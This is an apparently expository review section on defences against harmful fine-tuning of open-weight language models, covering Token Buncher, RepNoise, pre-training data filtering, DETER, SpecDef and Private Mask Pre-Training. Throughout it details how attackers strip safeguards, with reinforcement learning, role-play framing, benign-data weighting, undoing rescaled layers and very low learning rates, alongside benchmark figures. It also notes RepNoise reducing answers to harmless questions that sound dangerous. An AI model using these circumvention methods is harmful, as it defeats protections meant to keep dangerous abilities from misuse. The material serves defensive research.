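In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) found reinforcement learning a more dangerous attack than supervised fine-tuning because it does so little damage to the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the share of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 5.8% to 78.6% and left accuracy on school maths almost unchanged, at 89.2%. Supervised fine-tuning at a common learning rate produced 65.5% unsafe answers and cut maths accuracy to 33.2%. Models protected with SEAM and CTRAP still gave 71.9% and 68.7% unsafe answers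 after the reinforcement learning attack.

Token Buncher removes the variety in the model's answers that reinforcement learning needs. GRPO, the algorithm in this attack, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If the model gives the same refusal every time, the rewards are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to reward low entropy on 10,000 harmful prompts and closeness to the original model's predictions on 800 harmless ones. They also show that the attacker's gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy.

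With low entropy alone, harmful words could still re-emerge once the refusal weakened, because the less likely tokens kept their relative order. A second component, the Token Noiser, trains the model to put 99% of the probability on the refusal's next token and to scatter the remaining 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that raises the probability of unlikely tokens then amplifies this noise, and the answers become gibberish.

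Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, unsafe answers stayed below 2% on both benchmarks. Lengthening the attack to 500 steps made little difference. Framing harmful requests as role-play or invented scenarios raised the rate to about 14%, until the defender added a tenth of that data to its own training. An attacker can also begin with supervised fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that this damaged the model's maths ability, more so when they added SEAM's loss, but they acknowledge that the attack can still recover a harmful tone.

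### Whether innocent fine-tuning sets off the trap

These traps seem to leave fine-tuning on clearly harmless data largely unaffected, as the trainability condition requires. After fine-tuning on film reviews, news or maths, SEAM's accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below the original model's. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, and general ability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. CTRAP's average accuracy on the same three kinds of task was within a percentage point of ordinary training. Its largest single loss was on maths with Qwen2 7B, which scored 57.5% instead of 60.5%.

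SDD's score on MMLU rose by two points after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and Token Buncher's model learned number puzzles and school maths about as quickly as the original. None of these tests covers a legitimate user whose data overlaps with harmful data, such as a company training a moderation tool on abusive messages.

### Whether harmless data lets an attacker avoid it

The closest test mixes harmful examples into ordinary instructions. With 20% harmful data, the largest share tested, Wang and colleagues measured 9.5% harmfulness for SEAM, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. They describe the result as "graceful utility degradation", but ability hardly changed, from 50.9% before the attack to 50.8% after it. That is good for a user with a contaminated dataset, but it also means that harmfulness stayed low because the model resisted the fine-tuning, not because the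 fine-tuning damaged it. SEAM's harmfulness had still risen from 4.0% with no harmful data to just under the 10% line.

The two-weight example suggests why harmless data might help an attacker. If the attacker gives both losses equal weight, the combined gradient is (3, 4) + (−4, −2) = (−1, 2). A step with η = 0.01 then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.05, a fifth as much as before, and leaves the benign loss unchanged. Putting slightly more weight on the benign loss lowers both. Some weighting will lower both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

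Wang and colleagues tried such an attack with a weight of up to 0.2 on the benign loss. Harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and ability from 42.7% to 44.6%, so the attacker gained a little on both. They reported no results for larger weights, and they leave to future work any attacks designed to preserve ability.

### Reading harmfulness and ability together

A harmfulness score or an ability score can be misleading by itself. In one attack on Qwen2.5 3B, SEAM's harmfulness score was 52.5%, which looks like a failure, but ability had dropped to 25.7%, about the level of guessing. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked CTRAP on Zephyr 7B for longer, ability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, which shows some damage, but the model still worked and its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1.

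A fall in ability doesn't prove that a trap caused it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the undefended Qwen model lost more than half its maths accuracy under supervised fine-tuning, which is why SDD's missing comparison matters.

The choice of ability test also matters. On Qwen2.5 7B, Wang and colleagues found that SEAM lowered average multiple-choice accuracy only from 65.9% to 63.3% before any attack. On written maths problems, Feng and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 36.4%. Feng and colleagues used SEAM's default settings, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each model, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

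## Removing what harmful fine-tuning builds on

Most of the defences so far take a model that has already learned the restricted material and make that material harder to bring out. Other researchers have tried to erase the material from a trained model or to prevent the model from learning it at all.

### Suppressed and absent knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared suppressing a model's hazardous knowledge with leaving that knowledge out of its training data. They trained one language model on web text that included biology relevant to weapons, then suppressed that knowledge with circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original directions while its activations on harmless text stay the same. They trained a second model of the same size on text without the hazardous biology. They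 then fine-tuned both models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The first model quickly regained the suppressed knowledge, while the second model's knowledge of the subject did not increase.

The Wikipedia articles could not have taught the first model about dangerous pathogens, so it must still have had the knowledge. Retained knowledge is probably why so many safeguards fail after a few dozen or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, describe what fine-tuning usually learns as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that pre-training built. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, which takes a small change to the weights and few examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning is efficient because safety training alters small, localized structures in the model instead of reorganizing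 it. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it each fact.

### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to erase harmful material from a finished model. Their method, RepNoise, needs pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one safe and one harmful. It minimizes

L = L_safe + α × L_noise − β × log L_harm

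L_safe is the usual loss on the safe answers and preserves the model's other abilities. The defender raises L_harm, the loss on the harmful answers, and the logarithm stops this term from dominating the others. RepNoise calculates L_harm at every layer by applying the model's output layer to the activations there, so training also penalizes any middle layer that can predict harmful text.

L_noise, the distinctive term, measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the same distance that non-transferable learning uses to separate domains. RepNoise also calculates this term at every layer, skipping the words of the question, which the safe and harmful versions share. The idea is that if harmful text produces only noise inside the network, an attacker has no useful features to build on.

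This argument has a gap because L_noise compares the activations as a collection with a collection of random vectors, and a collection can look random without losing any information. If a network assigned each harmful sentence its own fixed random vector, the vectors together would look like noise, but each one would still identify its sentence.

The ablation also suggests that the noise term does not erase much by itself. The defense worked only when L_noise and L_harm were combined. Without L_harm, a weak attack raised the model's harmfulness score to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Without L_noise, the model resisted weak attacks, but its score reached 0.71 after the strongest one.

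### How RepNoise performed

The main test used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and a large collection of harmful questions and answers. The table shows harmfulness scores after one pass through the attacker's examples at two learning rates. With 10,000 examples, an attack took 1,250 steps.

| Starting model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
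|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise resisted every attack shown. But the random network has the highest score in the table, even though it can hardly have learned anything useful about crime from 10,000 examples. Rosati and colleagues explain that it mimics the harmful text. The score evidently measures how harmful an answer sounds more than how much it would help someone do harm.

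In these attacks, the defender had trained on the same examples as the attacker. The defence held nearly as well when the two used different halves of the collection, or when the defender left out whole categories such as crime or violence. It did not extend to other collections. An attack with 100 questions from a different source, repeated 25 times, raised the score to 0.74. Adding 230 other questions from that source to the defender's data reduced this to 0.01. When the attacker trained on toxic text instead of answers to questions, a weak attack left the defended model more toxic than the undefended one (0.63 against 0.40).

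Stronger training also defeats RepNoise. With 10,000 examples, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ brought the score to 0.74, and at 8 × 10⁻⁵ a second pass was enough to defeat it. The result also depends on the random seed. At the lower rate, one model withstood three passes, while another trained with a different seed failed within one. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and did not report averages over seeds because of it.

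The defense has little effect on legitimate users. General-knowledge accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. However, it fully answered only 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

### Depth, and what remains inside

Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to RepNoise changing the whole network, not just the layers near the output. When they raised the harmful loss without the noise term or the layer-by-layer calculation, most of the change was in the last layers, and the defence withstood only weak attacks.

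To test this explanation, they froze parts of the 32-layer network while applying RepNoise. With the first ten or so layers frozen, RepNoise gave no protection, and a weak attack raised the score to 0.73. With the middle layers frozen, the defence withstood the weakest attack but not stronger ones. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. However, freezing only the last layer let the 10,000-example attack reach 0.67, even though freezing that layer and the eleven before it kept the score at 0.13. This inconsistency may be chance, given how much RepNoise varies with the seed.

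The freezing test shows that the early layers have to change, but not that they lose information. To check whether they do, Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's activations. With the settings used in the main experiments, average probe accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original model, which was not statistically significant. An earlier version of RepNoise that put more weight on L_harm reduced probe accuracy more clearly but resisted attacks less well. So the version that resisted fine-tuning better had apparently removed almost none of the information the probe could detect.

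The probe was no more accurate on a successfully attacked model than on the original. This supports the view that harmful fine-tuning draws on what a model already contains, but only modestly, because recognizing a harmful answer takes much less knowledge than writing a useful one.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering the pre-training data

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem of erasing knowledge by removing the relevant documents before pre-training. Their filter has two stages.

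1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about the restricted subject. Its training data included documents labelled by experts.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, including a final phase of 50 billion tokens of more specialized text. For the first 500 billion tokens, both of the main filtered models used only the blocklist, which removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the total. In the final phase, one model used the blocklist alone and the other used both filtering stages.

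A model can answer many of the standard biosecurity questions in WMDP, the benchmark used to test TAR, without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version and showed no loss of ability on tests of other subjects.

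The attacker then fine-tuned on hazardous biology for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. This held for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, though all the attacks used the same learning rate.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computation required would not deter attackers. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and suggest that data may be the obstacle instead, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. However, dangerous material may be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitute in WMDP.

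They also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, using versions of the real documents that a language model had altered. This slowed attacks slightly at best and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model with web search could find such text itself, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read it without the model's help.

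Circuit breaking covers this gap because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, regardless of its source. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

### DETER: suppression during pre-training

Filtering leaves a model to pick up whatever it can about the restricted subject from the remaining text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi put some of the discarded documents to use by training against them during pre-training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones, amounting to 20% of all tokens. The model trained normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it took one step in the opposite direction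 on the most medical of the discarded documents:

new θ = θ + c × η × ∇L_medical(θ)

Here η is the current learning rate and c, usually 5, sets the suppression strength. In practice, an optimizer scales this step as it does the ordinary ones.

Raising a loss this way caused problems for SOPHON and TAR, which switched to gentler objectives. During pre-training, however, it worked better than six alternatives, including TAR's entropy maximization. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training steps maintain useful predictions outside medicine, while the suppression steps only have to counter medical predictions.

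The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to train each model to match an unfiltered model's loss, at the most effective learning rate tried. Token filtering hides individual medical words as well as whole passages. The unlearning method, RMU, pushes a trained model's activations on medical text toward a random vector. Here it was applied to the filtered model.

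| Weights | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while unlearning never added much to filtering. But every model in the comparison eventually reached the target, and the largest DETER model needed only 2.09 million tokens to do so. That is about 0.01% of its pre-training data and less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks.

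The filtered models here gave way after about 100,000 tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. Different measures probably explain much of the gap. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it needs facts to answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their two largest models, the DETER models still ended up worse at medical questions than the filtered ones. However, they were no worse than the models with token filtering, so DETER had lost its lead over that method on this more practical test.

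DETER keeps separate optimizer running averages for ordinary training and suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi let the two share averages for comparison, the smallest model's medical loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of the attack. The model also became much worse at biology.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data from a leading model

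Moonshot tried data removal on a far larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot says this weakened the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

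Casper and colleagues had listed hacking as a case where filtering might work poorly, because the dangerous ability is closely tied to useful ones. Removal may also have come too late for some material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it would have started with whatever K3 had learned, unless Moonshot had already filtered K3's pre-training data.

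An outside test suggests that the model is still good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on simulated networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three new networks. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores whatever hacking skill the model lost, but an attacker may not need fine-tuning, since the model is already so capable as released.

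### Cost, precision and timing

RepNoise takes the least computation of these methods to apply, with one pass over 10,000 pairs of answers, but it is sensitive to its settings, so a defender may need many attempts. Filtering adds little computation to a pre-training run that a developer is already planning. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running the classifier took 0.83% of the computation used for training. DETER adds one extra step to every 50. However, applying either filtering or DETER to an existing model requires repeating the whole pre-training run.

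Filtering works best when the danger comes from specific facts found in recognizable documents. It has done little to prevent toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues say filtering has also failed on some narrow scientific topics. RepNoise targets many kinds of harmful answers, but only those that resemble the defender's examples.

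A crude filter also discards a lot of harmless text. In the final phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text could affect a model in ways standard tests miss. Classifier mistakes matter more with DETER, which may train the model against a mislabelled harmless document instead of just leaving it out.

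The developer also has to choose the restricted subject before pre-training, and may not discover that the filter is faulty until the run ends. DETER allows a little more flexibility. In a model with 521 million weights, starting suppression 60% of the way through training gave slightly more resistance than starting at the beginning (16.0 times the filtered model's tokens instead of 13.5), though it did more damage to biology. But the filtering still ran from the start. A developer who learns of a new danger after pre-training must either repeat the run or use methods such as RepNoise or circuit breaking on a model that already holds the knowledge.

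## Impeding all fine-tuning: rescaled weights and private masks

Nearly every method so far needs examples of the harm it is meant to block, and most work less well when the attacker's data differs from the defender's. A developer can avoid both problems by making the released model hard to fine-tune for anything. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* argues that developers have little choice, because they can't foresee how people will repurpose a model. But this approach also impedes harmless uses, so someone adapting the model to a minority language faces the same obstacle as someone adapting it to weapons design.

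### SpecDef: stretching one layer and shrinking the next

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. In effect, it rotates its input, stretches or shrinks it along a set of perpendicular directions, and rotates the result. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is the maximum factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input.

SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), the method Rosati and colleagues developed in their work on convergence rates, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a constant α. It then adds a new layer directly after each one to shrink the same directions by the same factor. If the original matrix is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are the rotations and Σ holds the singular values, SpecDef replaces it with two matrices:

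inflated layer = U(TΣ)Vᵀ

compensating layer = UT⁻¹Uᵀ

T is a diagonal matrix with α in the chosen positions and 1 in the others. Multiplying the two layers together gives UΣVᵀ again, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors.

SpecDef requires no data or training. By default, it inflates the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model with about 20 billion weights, took under 15 seconds. Even with α set to one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

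### Why the learning rate has to shrink

For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and w, and its output is u × w. Both weights start at 1, and the attacker wants an output of 2, so the loss is ½(uw − 2)². The curvature of the loss is w² along u and u² along w, so both start at 1. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves both weights to 1.1 and the output to 1.21.

Now suppose the defender releases the model with u = 1,000 and w = 0.001. The output is still 1, but the curvature along w rises to 1,000,000. Gradient descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, which here is 0.000002. At the old rate of 0.1, w jumps to about 100 and the output to about 100,000.

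A network usually has one learning rate for all its weights. If the attacker lowers it to 0.000001 to keep w stable, a weight with a curvature of 1 covers a millionth of its remaining distance per step and takes about 693,000 steps to get halfway. At very low rates, updates can also become too small for the computer's number format to register. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models stop learning below a rate of about 10⁻⁶.

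They prove a lower bound that connects a layer's singular values to the curvature of the whole network:

σ(H) ≥ σ(A) × σ(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

H is the Hessian, B is the inflated matrix, and A and C are the factors on either side of B in one block of the Hessian. For H and B, σ means the largest singular value. The cosines measure how well the matrices' main directions line up, and if either is zero, the bound gives no information. In a small three-layer network, raising the middle layer's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the Hessian's from about 1.5 to 580 on average. This was well above the bound, which averaged 309.

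As with a large condition number, high curvature alone does not prove that training will be slow. The theory behind SpecDef starts from a classical guarantee that gradient descent reaches a nearly flat point within

(L × d / ε)² steps

where L is an upper limit on the curvature, d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is the size of gradient that counts as nearly flat. Rosati and colleagues treat this as the number of steps an attacker needs, but it is only a number that is always enough. In the two-weight model, at a learning rate of 0.000001, w moves from 0.001 to 0.002 and the output reaches 2 in a single step. The inflated layers may therefore learn quickly at rates that leave the rest of the network almost unchanged.

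### SpecDef on language models

Rosati and colleagues first tested whether an attacker could restore biosecurity knowledge that an unlearning method called ELM had removed from Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker fine-tuned all the weights on WMDP questions. Each run ended when accuracy passed 60%, after 510 steps, or when the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) doubled. The researchers call this doubling "divergence" and count it as a success for the defence. The table gives run length and final accuracy, each averaged over three runs.

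| Learning rate | Without SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10⁻⁶ | 120 steps, 61.6% | 176 steps, 42.4% | 13 steps, 20.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 steps, 64.4% | 26 steps, 27.8% | 10 steps, 22.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26 steps, 65.8% | 16 steps, 24.3% | 10 steps, 21.7% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 steps, 65.1% | 10 steps, 21.8% | 10 steps, 19.0% |

With α at 10,000, every run diverged before the model relearned the subject. None of the ten earlier defences in the comparison worked across the same range of learning rates.

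Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. When the attacker trained Llama on harmful questions and answers, α = 10,000 made some but not all runs diverge at every learning rate. All runs diverged only at α = 1,000,000, where a classifier rated at most 4.3% of the answers harmful.

Too small a multiplier can help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making training unstable. At the lowest learning rate, the unprotected Llama took 293 steps to pass 60% harmful answers. With α at 1,000, the average run ended after 33 steps with 67.4% harmful answers, but at least one of the three runs had diverged, and the classifier can mistake garbled text for harmful text. The evidence is clearer for a model already protected by RepNoise, because none of those runs diverged. That model gave 9.8% harmful answers after 2,597 steps. Adding SpecDef with α at 1,000 raised this to 70.5% in 40 steps.

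GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar threshold when the attacker used LoRA. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, undoing its safeguards took 580 steps without SpecDef. With α at 1,000, harmful answers averaged 67% after 16 steps, though again at least one run had diverged. With α at 10,000, every run diverged at all three learning rates.

These tests stopped as soon as perplexity doubled, so they do not show whether a model would recover with further training. They also covered only learning rates at which the original model learns. An attacker facing inflated gradients would naturally try lower rates, and the results on image generators suggest that this can work.

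### Black images and very low learning rates

For Stable Diffusion, Rosati and colleagues rescaled up to 48 matrices in the cross-attention layers, the same layers that IMMA changes. They started from versions with either nudity or Van Gogh's style erased, and attacked the models with 50 passes of LoRA training.

In the nudity test, each attacked model generated about 200 pictures. On average, 119 pictures from the unprotected model contained nudity, compared with 62 from the model protected by IMMA. SpecDef reduced the number to zero when it rescaled all 48 matrices with α at 10,000. Rescaling a single matrix by the same factor gave little protection, leaving 103 pictures with nudity.

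In the style test, at the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the unprotected and IMMA models regained the style within ten passes, while SpecDef with α at 10,000 prevented relearning. But in the strongest settings, the attacked model produced only black images. As with SEAM's collapse, the attacker can start again from the downloaded file.

The attack on the SpecDef model succeeded at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. Measured by DINO features, the model's pictures resembled the reference images slightly more than those of an unprotected model did after the standard attack. The IMMA model's pictures stayed more than 50% less similar at these rates, probably because the rates are too low for ordinary weights to learn much. SpecDef seems to have made these rates usable, as in the two-weight example. Raising α to one million restored much of the protection at both rates. A defender therefore has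 to choose α for the lowest learning rate that works on the rescaled model, which can be well below the lowest that works on the original.

### Optimizers that take curvature into account

An attacker could also use an optimizer designed for steep and uneven losses. Rosati and colleagues tried three on the Llama model. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature along each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update's singular values are roughly equal.

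With α at only 1,000, Sophia failed at every learning rate tested, and AdaHessian did the same with α at 10,000. Muon did better, and at its highest learning rate, setting α to 1,000 sped up the attack, cutting the average from 316 steps to 140 with a final accuracy of 62%. With α at 10,000, some Muon runs at the lowest learning rate did not diverge, but all of them diverged with α at 100,000.

Curvature estimates for individual weights miss much of the curvature that SpecDef creates, because that curvature comes largely from pairs of weights in different layers. Newton's method uses the full Hessian, but its speed also depends on how fast the curvature changes as the weights move, and SpecDef often increases that rate.

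Rosati and colleagues also trained a three-layer network to separate points on two intertwined spirals, a test small enough to allow exact calculations. After applying SpecDef, they searched again for the best settings, including learning rates as low as 10⁻⁹. Adam's best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 64.8%. The accuracy of KFAC, which approximates the curvature of whole layers, fell from 83.5% to 61.6%. Lowering the learning rate therefore does not always restore the attack's accuracy. Newton's method hardly changed, at about 62%, but its accuracy was already poor before SpecDef.

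### What an informed attacker can undo

All these attackers treated the released file as an ordinary model. SpecDef's inflated and compensating layers are adjacent, with no nonlinearity between them, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who notices this can combine them. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* argues more generally that an informed attacker can detect the known ways of rescaling a network without changing its outputs, and can reverse them with negligible effort.

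A defender might find a better way to hide the rescaling, so Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit for the wider class of methods that preserve a model's outputs while raising its largest curvature as high as the defender likes.

First, the high curvature must come from the weight matrices. The proof assumes a feed-forward network, in which layers follow one another in sequence. It also assumes that inputs are limited in size and that the functions between the layers, and their first and second derivatives, do not amplify differences much. The inputs and functions can then add only limited curvature, so only the weights can add an unlimited amount. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to transformers and other common designs under mild further assumptions.

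Second, an attacker can spread a large stretch over several layers. A factor of 1,000,000 is the product of two factors of 1,000, or of three factors of 100. If M is the largest singular value in a network of n layers, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers is enough to reduce it to

M^(1/k)

without changing the outputs. The model therefore grows in proportion to k, while k grows only with the logarithm of M. If training can tolerate a largest singular value of 100, for example, an M of one million needs k = 3 and an M of one trillion needs k = 6. The defender can raise M a millionfold for almost nothing, but this only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

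In a test on Llama with one inflated layer, the attacker could restore training by adding one layer with α at 100,000, two at one million and three at one billion. A fully rescaled model took more work, because moderate singular values in many layers multiply together. For a language model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed about four times as many parameters with α at 100,000, six times as many at one million and ten times as many at ten million. SpecDef had already more than doubled the model's size. In one of these attacks, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are easy to accommodate for a model this small, but for one with a trillion weights, a severalfold increase in memory could exclude many attackers, though not a well-funded one.

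### How far the limit reaches

Rosati and colleagues describe their result as "*provably* ruling out convergence-rate control as a path to security guarantees" and write that any open-weight safety method that maximizes the time to learn an unsafe task is subject to the attack. But the theorems apply only to methods that work by inflating curvature. They show how to shrink singular values but don't establish how many training steps the attacker will then need. The evidence that training becomes fast again comes from the experiments.

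Most earlier defences do not seem to belong to this class. Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of models protected by TAR, RepNoise and several unlearning methods, and found no singular value above about 15 and little difference from the unprotected model. They suggest that these defences make the loss locally flat for the harmful data, and state that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". Other experiments broke those defences, but those results are separate from the theorem.

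*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* gives a different reason for pessimism, which is that a defender who trains a model to resist training has to use the same gradients as the attacker. The paper tested this by training a small digit classifier with a reward for high curvature and a penalty for any change in outputs, using 29 weightings of the two aims and three learning rates. No run produced weights that had high curvature and also preserved the original outputs, although simple rescaling shows that such weights exist. This result is evidence rather than proof, and it comes from one small network with curvature as a proxy for resistance.

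The wider claim, that obstructing optimization can never provide security, therefore remains unproved. It is still a reasonable working assumption for defences that leave all of a model's weights open to inspection. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking for security guarantees in hardware checks and in forms of encryption that let people run a model without free access to its weights.

### Private Mask Pre-Training: keeping part of the recipe secret

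*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* proposes Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP), which, unlike SpecDef, gives authorized users alone a special way to fine-tune the model. PMP draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn nearly as well by itself.

1. The developer trains the network briefly, for 500 steps in the experiments. At each step, it ranks all the weights by the size of their gradients and marks the top 70%.
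2. Once the marked set has stayed almost the same for five steps, the developer fixes it. This list of marked weights is the mask.
3. The network starts again from its random initial weights, and pre-training updates only the marked ones. The other 30% keep their random values, but the network still uses them in its calculations.
4. The developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret. Authorized users receive it and fine-tune only the marked weights.

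Anyone without the mask will normally update every weight, including the frozen ones. The trained weights have adapted to the frozen ones, so moving the frozen ones should disturb the model. In a test, the loss stayed low when only the weights in the mask moved in a random direction, but rose steeply when all the weights did.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. It assumes that the loss is nearly flat along the trained weights and curves upward along the frozen ones, and concludes that a small enough fine-tuning step will on average raise the pre-training loss by at least c × η², where η is the learning rate and c is a positive constant. But the frozen weights never reached a minimum, so the loss generally has a slope along them. That slope adds a term proportional to η, which outweighs the η² term when η is small. Even according to the proof sketch, this term could be negative. The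 conclusion is also only about the pre-training loss, and a model can get worse at predicting general text while getting better at an attacker's task.

### What fine-tuning without the mask achieved

The experiments compared versions of GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, pre-trained with and without PMP. Each was then fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of tests of English comprehension. The table shows TinyLlama's accuracy on seven of these tests when fine-tuning updated every weight.

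| Task | PMP model as released | PMP model, fine-tuned without the mask | Ordinary model, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 50.8% | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 38.7% | 78.2% | 86.5% |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 50.7% | 63.8% | 79.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 32.8% | 59.5% | 71.2% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 40.2% | 69.4% | 71.3% |
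| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 63.7% | 61.6% | 68.4% |
| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 53.8% | 46.6% | 54.2% |

Fine-tuning without the mask still helped on most tasks. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 25 points, compared with 32 for the ordinary model. Across all nine scores in the paper, the average gain was about 17 points with PMP and 30 without it, so PMP removed a little over two fifths of the benefit. PMP impeded fine-tuning more on GPT-2. Accuracy on film reviews rose only from 50.0% to 65.9%, while the ordinary version reached 79.2%, and the gain on duplicate questions was less than two points.

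TinyLlama's disadvantage persisted at three common learning rates and with more passes through the data. Choosing the mask at random made unauthorized fine-tuning more effective on most tasks, which suggests that the gradient ranking helps impede it.

It is harder to tell whether PMP preserves a model's abilities. Guessing scores about 50% on SST-2 and QNLI, which have two possible answers, and about 33% on MNLI, which has three. The released models scored at roughly these levels with or without PMP, so they had little ability to lose. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* makes the same criticism.

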